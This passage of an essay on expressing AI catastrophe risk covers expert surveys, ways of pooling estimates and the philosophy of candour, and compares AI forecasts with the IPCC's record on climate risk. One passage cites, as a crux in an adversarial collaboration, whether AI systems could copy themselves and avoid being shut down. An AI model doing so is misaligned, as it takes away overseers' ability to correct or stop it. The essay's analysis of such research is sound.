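Ressa described the report both as building "toward the center" and as "the minimum we all agree on". These can be far apart. Suppose one member puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1%, most put it near 10% and a few put it at 50%. The centre is 10%, but the strongest statement everyone would sign is "at least 1%". If the report is the minimum, governments mainly learn from it what the least worried member thinks. The danger could be lower even than that, since all 40 members might be too worried.

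Bengio also argued for keeping truth and preferences separate because mixing them distorts the truth, as has happened to some extent in political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. This is a good reason to leave policy recommendations out of the report. It doesn't explain the separate message, because "grossly underestimated" is a claim about how large the risks are, not a preference. The message separated what two members believed from what all 40 could agree on.

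A minister who understands this learns something useful, namely that two people who know the evidence well are more worried than their report sounds. But she can't tell how much more, because the phrase includes no number and doesn't identify who is underestimating the risks. She also doesn't learn how many of the other 38 members agree.

The labels didn't make clear when Ressa was speaking for herself. The United Nations (2026) called the text a "personal message" in its press release, but also said that all the members serve in a personal capacity, which makes the report personal too. The same release quoted Ressa, as co-chair, saying that the risks were "too high", which is partly a value judgement. She was clearer at the briefing, when she told reporters that she was speaking "not as a panel chair" before urging them to take the issue to the public if governments failed to act.

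The two voices probably informed careful readers and confused others. The co-chairs could have prevented much of the confusion by saying which findings they would have worded more strongly and giving their own probabilities.

### How much evidence is enough?

Many philosophers think scientists can't fully keep to Bengio's line between truth and preferences. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 with the example of dioxins, a group of pollutants. Regulators will shut down useful businesses if scientists wrongly conclude that dioxins cause cancer, and people will go on being exposed to dioxins if scientists wrongly conclude that they don't. Douglas thinks scientists have a moral responsibility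 to weigh both errors.

Philosophers call the chance of such errors inductive risk. The argument challenges the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in justifying a scientific finding. According to the philosopher Matthew Brown, arguments against this view go back at least to the late nineteenth century, and most specialists now reject the ideal.

Suppose an AI expert can say only "AI is a catastrophic danger" or "AI is not a catastrophic danger". Let *p* be her probability of catastrophe, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed catastrophe. Raising the alarm has the lower expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *M*/*F* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*.

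| Expert's probability | Raises the alarm if a missed catastrophe is at least this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 19 |

The expert at 80% would raise the alarm even if she thought a false alarm was three times as bad as a missed catastrophe, so her values hardly affect her verdict. The verdict of the expert at 5% depends on her values. She may think extinction is far more than 19 times as bad as some needless regulation, while a colleague with the same 5% estimate worries that a false alarm would set medical progress back by decades. They would then give the minister opposite verdicts even though they agree about the evidence.

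Gregor Betz replied in 2013 that scientists don't have to give verdicts. They can report a range, state their assumptions or say only that an outcome is possible given what they know. If necessary, they can keep weakening a claim until it is as well established as the fact that plutonium is toxic. Elected officials can then decide how much risk to accept. Betz's model is the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, under which authors make weaker claims when they know less. Douglas had already objected that someone must still judge whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this judgment also depends on how much harm an error would cause. Betz thinks a carefully hedged claim can leave no doubt large enough to matter in practice.

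Hedging of this kind loses most of the information when it is applied to AI. Both experts can say with great confidence that they can't rule out a catastrophe, but the minister then can't tell that one believes the chance is 5% and the other 80%. She learns much more if they give their numbers, though neither expert can establish her number beyond reasonable doubt. But "I believe it is 80%" is a claim about the speaker, so an expert can be confident that it is true even if the 80% is badly wrong. The minister can then decide how far to trust that expert's judgement.

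Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, replied to Betz in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims. The IPCC's rule that authors need high confidence before they state a probability illustrates the difficulty, because somebody has to decide how much evidence counts as high.

John (2015), in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, claims that the argument from inductive risk doesn't apply when scientists address the public, so it doesn't justify using their own values there. An adviser who knows a minister's priorities can judge how much evidence she would want before acting, but a nation's citizens have conflicting priorities. On this view, the expert whose estimate is 5% might privately tell a very cautious minister to treat AI as dangerous, but in public should give the 5% and let people draw their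 own conclusions.

### When candour may not serve the audience

John has also questioned candour itself. In 2018 John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denied that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, summarises his reasons before disputing them:

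- **Sincerity.** A spokesperson can properly announce a consensus she privately rejects, because listeners rely on the institution's standards and not on her beliefs. She should also keep quiet about some things she does believe, such as conclusions from evidence that nobody has reviewed.
- **Openness.** Many people have a naive picture of how science works, so seeing the real thing can destroy their trust.
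- **Honesty about uncertainty.** Admitting doubt can paralyse policy, and a falsely precise claim may leave people with truer beliefs. John accepts that honesty should be the default.

The argument about spokespeople seems right. A UN panel member whose p(doom) is 80% should present the agreed findings when she speaks for the panel, and give her own view only after making clear that it is hers. The objection about unreviewed beliefs is harder for supporters of candour to answer, because no p(doom) has passed anything like peer review. Neither expert should present her estimate as a scientific finding, though both can offer theirs as opinions.

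John's argument about uncertainty is the most dangerous of the three for AI. The expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% might use it to justify telling the minister that catastrophe is certain unless she acts, and the expert who puts it at 80% might use it to justify saying 20% because that sounds more reasonable. Once a minister finds out that worried experts halve their figures, she may double everyone's, turning an honest 5% into 10%.

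Moore (2018) compares John's position with a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors would not tell patients they had cancer. Some of the doctors feared, without good evidence, that the patients would kill themselves. Moore argues that experts often distrust the public and that their reasons can be poor, as this example shows. Figdor adds that people choose among competing sources, so honesty matters most to scientific institutions that can no longer count on being believed.

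Honest experts may still lose some trust. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust while openness about bad news lowers it. It proposes teaching the public that science is fallible, so that bad news comes as less of a shock. A minister with one minute to listen won't learn this, so a candid researcher has to accept that she may lose some of the minister's trust.

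### Nobody can predict the effect

A researcher who shades her estimate to influence people needs to know how they will react. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, doubts that anyone does. He finds little evidence for the assumptions behind the suggestion that climate scientists play down the worst cases because fear discourages people from acting. This would put the scientists in a "reverse double ethical bind", minimising the danger to win support for preventing it. The suggestion assumes that the truth discourages people, that reassurance motivates them even after allowing for the credibility scientists would lose if people found out, and that scientists express hope they don't feel.

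He points out that a bold statement can widen what politicians are willing to discuss or cause a backlash that shuts discussion down. Both have happened, and climate scientists have no special skill in predicting which will happen. This counts against both Soares and his critics, since they draw opposite lessons from the same vetoed bill. It also suggests a more modest case for candour. A researcher knows what she believes much better than she knows how a minister will react, so she should say what she believes when she has no good evidence about the reaction.

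### Company leaders who build what they fear

Candour is harder to judge when the speaker runs an AI company. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25% while his company builds some of the most capable systems. A high figure might help such a company by making its products sound powerful, or by encouraging rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, which is roughly what Vance suspected. It might also hurt the company by frightening customers and bringing unwanted regulation. An outsider can't tell from the number which effect matters more. Leaders who give a low figure have a more obvious conflict of interest, because they profit if governments believe them and leave them alone.

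It is fishier to build AI while fearing that it will cause extinction than to have that fear and ask only for annual reports. The usual defence is that someone less careful would build it anyway. In Soares's example of how to say this candidly, a developer says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and that ideally all the companies would shut down, but that he is building it because he expects to do it better than the next person.

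A single p(doom) isn't enough to assess that defence. Suppose a leader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% if his company continues, 27% if it alone stops and 2% if every company stops. The first two figures support staying in the race, since leaving would raise the risk by two percentage points. But a general halt would cut it by 23, so unless he thinks a halt would do more harm than that, he should ask governments for one. A minister who hears only "25%" should ask him for the other two figures and what he is doing to bring about a halt.

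## What the central estimate is when experts disagree

An expert could tell the minister what her colleagues think by quoting the median answer from a survey, but recent surveys have produced medians from 0.38% to 25% for outcomes that a newspaper could call AI doom. The figure depends on whom the surveyors asked, how they worded the question and how they combined the answers.

### Whom the surveys asked

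The most quoted figure, 5%, comes from a survey by AI Impacts. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned two other groups, specialists and superforecasters, in the tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The superforecasters' strong records are on questions that resolve within about two years. The institute gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. Hadshar published the AI results with the institute.

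Two surveys are more recent. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered questions before a summit on existential risk. Then, between 19 May and 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and published their answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
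| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
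| Panel of AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The rows measure different things, so ranking them from optimists to pessimists would be a mistake. The safety leaders' 25% covers nuclear war and engineered plagues as well as AI. One of them put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Their mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

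The tournament put the same questions to two groups, and the AI experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. It's hard to say which group the minister should believe. Superforecasters know more about forecasting and less about AI, and we can't yet tell from their accuracy on short-term questions whom to trust about 2100. The experts were also an unusual sample. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts, across all the tournament's subjects, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long worried about AI. About half the experts dropped out, as did a fifth of the superforecasters.

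Selection is even stronger among the safety leaders, since people who consider the danger negligible rarely make a career of preventing it. Selection can also work the other way, because someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may decide not to become an AI researcher, and AI Impacts would then not survey her.

In the 2026 panel, the central estimate depends heavily on what experts assume about the technology. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the median risk is five times as high. Superforecasters on the panel also seem to take AI risk in general seriously. Their median probability for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts.

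*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of asking 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Language models learn from what people write, so the minister shouldn't treat this as an independent estimate.

### How they worded the question

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. When it asked about "future AI advances" causing this outcome, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. When it added "within the next 100 years", the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%. When it asked about human inability to control advanced AI causing the outcome, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

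The last result is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, and one way can't be more likely than all of them together. The researchers who saw the narrower question probably gave higher answers because it described how the disaster could happen.

Wording had a larger effect on the same survey's forecasts of progress. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that even the combined forecasts are not an accurate guide.

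The most extreme example comes from a study of college graduates. Their estimates of the odds of an existential catastrophe fell by a factor of nearly a million when researchers asked for them in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events such as death by lightning. If AI researchers reacted the same way, their 5% estimate would be almost meaningless.

In *FAQ*, a reply to critics, Grace (2025) doubts that respondents would give far lower estimates if asked for odds instead of percentages. Someone who meant one in a million would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give about the same figures as those who haven't, or slightly higher ones. These are good reasons to doubt a millionfold error, but they don't rule out a tenfold one. AI Impacts could test for such an error by asking a random half of its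 next respondents for odds.

### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. About half of the participants gave 5% or more, so the survey is direct evidence of that view for only 7% or 8% of those contacted. Whether the result holds for the whole group depends on whether the 85% who didn't take part have similar views to those who did.

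Grace gives several reasons to believe the respondents are representative. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid participants, typically $50, so that people with no special interest in the topic would reply. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit over a question about extinction. Women and people who had studied in Asia were underrepresented, but this doesn't push the result in one direction, because women expected less extreme outcomes and people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk.

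Grace's best evidence against selection bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. If worried researchers had rushed to take part and inflated the overall median, this group's median should have been lower, so AI safety enthusiasts are unlikely to have produced the headline figure. The result also means that many of the people behind the figure had hardly considered the question, which is a reason to give it less weight.

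Other critics object to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, says he declined to take part because many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at everything. That criticism applies to a separate question about the long-run effects of such machines, where respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. It doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, which made no such assumption and had higher means.

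Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. The result for loss of control suggests that specifying how might produce higher estimates. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, noted that AI Impacts had left out AI ethics conferences, and others distrusted its funding from effective altruists. Grace told the magazine that the public ought to know whether most AI researchers see an existential risk, and has since written that the group had little incentive to please its funders.

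Grace concedes that experts' forecasts are unreliable and that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, because the question also covers disempowerment. The survey is good evidence that concern about catastrophe is common among AI researchers, but it only weakly supports a probability close to 5%.

The estimate is also three years old. Still, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5% while the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. Researchers evidently don't automatically raise their estimates of the danger when progress speeds up.

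### Three ways to combine the answers

Suppose five experts estimate the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date at 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 80%. A pooled estimate combines these into one probability using a stated rule, and three common rules give very different results.

| Rule | All five experts | Without the expert at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 3.5% |
| Mean | 21.5% | 6.9% |
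| Geometric mean of odds | 8.1% | 3.3% |

For the third rule, you first turn each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The five odds are about 0.005, 0.020, 0.053, 0.25 and 4. The fifth root of their product is 0.088, which converts back to a probability of 0.088/1.088, or about 8.1%.

The choice of rule can reverse a decision. The $10 trillion safety programme in the earlier example was worth its cost only if the probability of catastrophe was above 20%. A minister who uses the mean would approve it, and one who uses either of the other rules would reject it. The first minister would also reject it if the survey had not included the expert who estimated 80%.

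The **median** describes the typical expert well, and a few people who exaggerate or misread the question can't move it much. But it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried experts are. If the expert at 80% came down to 21%, the median would still be 5%. That makes it a poor basis for calculating expected loss.

The **mean** is the right probability if the minister thinks one of the five experts is right and each is equally likely to be that one. Each estimate then gets a weight of one fifth, and the weighted estimates add up to 21.5%. The expert at 80% accounts for 16 of those 21.5 points, so the minister has to ask whether that expert deserves a fifth of the weight. The mean also depends heavily on who is on the panel. If the panel adds a second expert at 80%, perhaps a colleague who relies on the same sources, the mean rises to 31%.

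The **geometric mean of odds** suits experts who are all estimating the same thing from similar evidence and tend to be wrong by some multiple, such as three or ten. It also gives the same result whether the panel updates on new evidence before or after pooling. If all five experts learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds also double, and the estimate rises from 8% to 15% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled 21.5% gives 35%, but updating each expert's estimate before averaging gives 27%.

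A single extreme answer can change this rule's estimate a lot. If the most optimistic expert says one in a million instead of 0.5%, the pooled estimate falls from 8.1% to 1.6%, although the mean barely changes. If the most pessimistic expert says 99.99% instead of 80%, the pooled estimate rises to 30%. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, and some of the tournament's forecasters gave that answer. This is a serious drawback for estimating AI risk, because few people can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-10,000 risk by intuition.

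In a briefing, the researcher could reasonably give the median as the typical expert's view and the mean as a rough guide to expected loss, labeling each. In the AI Impacts survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The minister could infer from the gap that a minority of researchers are far more worried than the rest.

Forecasts of quantities, such as the year in which AI reaches some milestone, also need to show how uncertain each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up only about half the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, which a chart of best guesses alone leaves out.

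### Why the experts still disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expects advanced AI to be an agent that develops drives of its own. The first group knew less of the safety literature. About 63% of the whole sample knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

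The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the term and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion (0.23²). Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about technology, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a mild treatment, but other researchers have tried a much stronger one.

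*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, arguing online and holding video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. By the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had gone from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Since most of the gap remained after this much study, ignorance can't explain much of it.

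The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The groups mostly wanted different evidence. The sceptics cared about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group cared about progress in alignment research.

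The concerned group and the sceptics also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. Both groups' median probability that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 was close to 90%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, their median probabilities were 40% and 30%, respectively. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing, and a survey that stops at 2100 will greatly understate the sceptics' concern.

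The tournament's results are consistent with this. When Hadshar's forecasters assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two medians fell from about nine to six, so disagreement about timing explained some of the gap but not most of it.

Differences in values don't seem to explain the rest. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from hundreds of podcast interviews. It compared about 7,500 pairs of opposing arguments on existential risk and traced each disagreement to its sources. About 40% of the sources were claims about what causes what, 26% were forecasts, 19% were claims about current facts, and only 11% were values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree that extinction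 would be unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the reasons they give on air may not be why they hold their views. But Rosenberg and colleagues also found that their participants disagreed mainly about how the world works.

Evidence should eventually resolve disagreements of that kind, but debate produces arguments rather than evidence, and the two sides weigh arguments differently. The concerned group in the 2023 project started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theories with many steps, so hearing another long argument would not change their minds.

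*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some participants blamed the tournament's format, citing anonymous teammates, hasty notes and feedback that took over a week to arrive. The 2023 project removed some of these obstacles and got much the same result, so they were probably not the main reason the disagreement persisted.

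Arguments do move people who haven't yet made up their minds. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and a physicist put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the 89 people who answered both surveys rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and were told to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks. But the pattern fits the other studies, in which people who had already thought hard about the question hardly changed their views.

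Both groups in the 2023 project said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. This is a concern for anyone pooling their opinions, because if experts partly follow one another, 50 similar estimates contain much less information than 50 independent ones.

### How climate scientists narrowed their range

Climate scientists once had a similar problem with climate sensitivity. In 1979 an American panel put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same likely range in 2013, after 34 years of research and with much better computers. In 2021 it narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C.

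The newest generation of climate models disagreed more than the one before, but the range of estimates for climate sensitivity still narrowed because scientists could check every proposed value against several kinds of observation. A very low sensitivity is hard to reconcile with the warming since the nineteenth century. A very high one would have made the last ice age colder than the geological evidence suggests, so a scientist who favoured 6°C had to explain that discrepancy, whatever her general outlook. Satellite measurements of clouds helped narrow the range at both ends.

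AI experts have nothing like the ice age record to check their estimates against. They share a growing body of test results, but they disagree about what those results imply for systems much more capable than today's. A demonstration that AI can evade shutdown would be the nearest thing to a common observation, but the people who studied that crux most closely expected it to close only a twentieth of the gap. The IPCC's best estimate of 3°C rests on evidence that would be the same whoever sat on the panel, whereas AI Impacts' 5% summarizes the opinions of the researchers who replied. A survey of different experts could change that figure even if no one had learned anything new about AI.

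## Whether climate assessments understated the danger

IPCC scientists work from the same evidence, but they still have to decide how much of it they need before they publish an alarming estimate. In a 2013 study, Brysse and colleagues hypothesized that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". Opponents of climate policy have long accused IPCC scientists of the opposite bias. If the least-drama bias exists, a minister who reads an official assessment should assume that the danger is greater than the published figures indicate.

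The IPCC has published projections since 1990, so anyone can now compare the early ones with what happened.

### The evidence for a least-drama bias

Brysse and colleagues' clearest case was sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Similarly, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2010) reported a measured rise of 3.4 millimetres a year, about 80% above the average model projection of 1.9.

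Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted. Its summer extent fell to a record low in 2007, below the IPCC's worst case, and to another record low in 2012. The summers in between stayed close to the long-term decline, which was also steeper than the models had predicted, so the mismatch was not just a result of two extreme years.

In the third case, the IPCC's projections up to 2009 all left out the greenhouse gases that permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, releases as it thaws. These gases cause more warming, so the projections were too low. Permafrost holds an estimated 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere, but this total doesn't show how far off the projections were, because only part of the carbon will escape. Gavin Schmidt thinks we can rule out a sudden release of methane large enough to affect the global climate,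 because the Arctic was warmer than today in the early Holocene, roughly 10,000 years ago, and no such release happened.

Brysse and colleagues also cite reviews by the US National Research Council and other groups, which found that IPCC projections may have been too conservative. These reviews relied on many of the same measurements, so they add less support than the same number of independent reviews would.

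Between 2008 and 2011, Brysse interviewed scientists who study the ozone layer, and O'Reilly interviewed scientists who study the West Antarctic ice sheet. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each report had underemphasised "the more extreme possibilities". He thought one reason was that later authors had become more cautious after the fossil fuel industry fiercely attacked Ben Santer, the lead author of the 1995 chapter that first attributed global warming to humans. Harris's testimony is useful because he was an insider, but a few interviews can't show how common this caution was.

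### Cases that do not fit

The IPCC's First Assessment Report, published in 1990, projected faster warming than occurred, and its middle estimate of sea level rise was also too high. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the next three reports, taken together, were about right on temperature and too low on sea level.

The IPCC was also slightly bolder than other experts about hurricanes. In 2007 it judged that humans had more likely than not contributed to an increase in intense storms. Three years later, ten specialists with a wide range of opinions said it was still uncertain whether the changes went beyond natural variation.

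Later events have weakened some of the 2013 evidence. Brysse and colleagues noted that carbon dioxide emissions had been following the highest scenarios and took this as a sign that a worst case had come true. Emissions have since grown slowly enough for ScenarioMIP to drop its highest scenario as implausible.

They also suspected that the IPCC had paid too little attention to a 2005 experiment with thousands of simplified climate models, which gave a probability of nearly 5% that climate sensitivity exceeds 8°C. The IPCC's very likely range now ends at 5°C, so in hindsight leaving such high values aside did little harm to its 2007 report.

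### The sea-level decision of 2007

The West Antarctic ice sheet contains enough ice to raise sea levels by about 5 metres, although even a rapid collapse would take centuries. In 2001 the IPCC judged that the ice sheet would remain stable until 2100, and gave a highly uncertain upper limit for how fast it might disintegrate after that.

New observations then undermined this judgement. In 2002 a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf, which floated beside the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks. The glaciers behind it sped up, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. The models of the time included neither the collapse nor the effect on the glaciers. Parts of West Antarctica were also changing much faster than the models implied, though some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation.

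The IPCC's fourth report, published in 2007, therefore had to project sea level without a reliable model of the ice. Brysse and colleagues identify four options.

| Option | What the authors did |
|---|---|
| Use the existing ice-sheet models and explain their faults | They decided against it, because the models were unreliable on changes in ice flow. |
| Estimate the ice loss by several simpler methods and print all the results | They considered it but declined, partly because the estimates were new and had not yet passed peer review. |
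| Leave out future changes in ice flow and call the result a probable lower bound | They considered it but did not adopt it. |
| Leave out future changes in ice flow, assume the ice keeps flowing at about its recent rate, and print the range with a caveat | They chose this option. |

The assessment projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century, and added that there was "no consensus" on the long-term future of the Antarctic ice.

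The top of the new range was lower than in 2001, so evidence that the ice was less stable than scientists had thought led to a more reassuring headline. Newspapers reported that the IPCC had "reduced" its predictions, as the NASA climate scientist James Hansen soon complained.

Richard Alley, an IPCC lead author, said he and his colleagues had "dug our heels in" because they didn't know enough to give an answer. That is a good reason for not estimating the effect of changes in ice flow, but not for declining to call the published range a lower bound, which would have needed the same calculations and no further knowledge of the ice. The main argument against calling it a lower bound is that the glaciers might have slowed down again, in which case the true figure could have been below the range. Even so, the IPCC could have printed "excluding changes in ice flow" beside the 0.59 metres wherever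 it appeared.

In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) blamed the IPCC's emphasis on agreement for drawing attention to expected outcomes, whose numbers then became anchored in policymakers' minds. In extracts published by Grist, they added that the caveats in the IPCC's full chapters were often cryptic or missing in the summaries. In their view, governments had needed consensus in the 1990s to establish that the problem was real, but by 2007 they needed to know about the extreme possibilities. They suggested that small teams, perhaps even competing ones, write short reports on particular dangers.

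Several of the IPCC authors responsible for the decision rejected this account. In *A closer look at the IPCC report*, Solomon, Alley and colleagues (2008) called it misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk. They later told the interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had.

A closer study of the decision partly supports them. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, found that new information had undermined the old consensus, but that the selection of authors and the way they worked together also mattered. None of the people they interviewed mentioned pressure to agree. Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, reprints much of their paper. The IPCC's working group on impacts, writing for the same 2007 report, did give a range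 of outcomes for the ice sheets' long-term effect on sea level and said how confident it was, so the physical scientists could probably have done something similar.

Curry, who has often criticised the IPCC for overconfidence, saw no misconduct. She thought that the 2001 report had stated its findings too confidently, and that the next report should have explained why it was less certain. She would also have preferred to see all the plausible scenarios, including rough calculations. She therefore objected to the missing ice, as did critics who think the IPCC warns too little.

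Other scientists soon published higher estimates. RealClimate (2010) listed four broad assessments and six papers, all concluding that the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100. The IPCC's 2021 range for very high emissions, 0.63 to 1.01 metres, lies entirely above the highest figure from 2007, although the two cover slightly different periods. The actual rise by 2100 is not yet known, but the IPCC evidently came to think its earlier range was too low.

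### Four explanations and what each predicts

Brysse and colleagues propose several causes for a least-drama bias, and other scientists have suggested more. The proposed causes overlap, but each should produce errors in different places.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| **Norms of restraint.** Scientists distrust conclusions that stir emotion. | Understatement in uncontroversial subjects too, and in individual papers as well as assessments |
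| **One-sided attack.** Critics punish exaggeration much more than understatement. | More understatement after attacks, and in the countries where attacks are common |
| **Consensus drafting.** A panel prints only what all its members accept. | Assessments milder than many of their authors' own views, with very optimistic views missing as well |
| **Preference for the quantifiable.** Authors leave out what models can't calculate. | Good projections where the models are good, and errors elsewhere whose direction depends on what is missing |

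The best evidence for norms of restraint comes from the debate over what killed the dinosaurs. In the 1980s, many geologists resisted the idea that a giant meteorite had caused the extinction. Anthony Hallam, a prominent opponent, found it "intuitively more satisfying" to look for causes among familiar events. No industry was pressing him to do so, which suggests that scientists can resist dramatic ideas without any political reason. But geologists had a particular reason to resist this one, because their field had associated sudden catastrophes with biblical floods and miracles since the nineteenth century. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that physicists and chemists do not share that history.

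Ordinary statistical rules can also produce one-sided errors. Suppose scientists test 100 suspected dangers, of which 50 are real. Their test wrongly confirms 5% of the imaginary dangers and detects 60% of the real ones. They will raise two or three false alarms and miss 20 real dangers, about eight misses for every false alarm. This can happen even if none of them fears drama, because they assume there is no effect until the evidence against that assumption is strong. The same rule would make them miss unexpected benefits.

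Hansen (2007) gave the best-known account of the pressure on individual scientists in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*. He recalled that John Mercer warned in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed to gain more authority than he did, and Hansen believed they also found it easier to get funding. The US Department of Energy withdrew promised funding from Hansen's own group after he published a paper on the effects of fossil fuels in 1981. At a 1989 conference, participants told a journalist that most of them would agree in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming had probably begun, but that they were reluctant to say so themselves.

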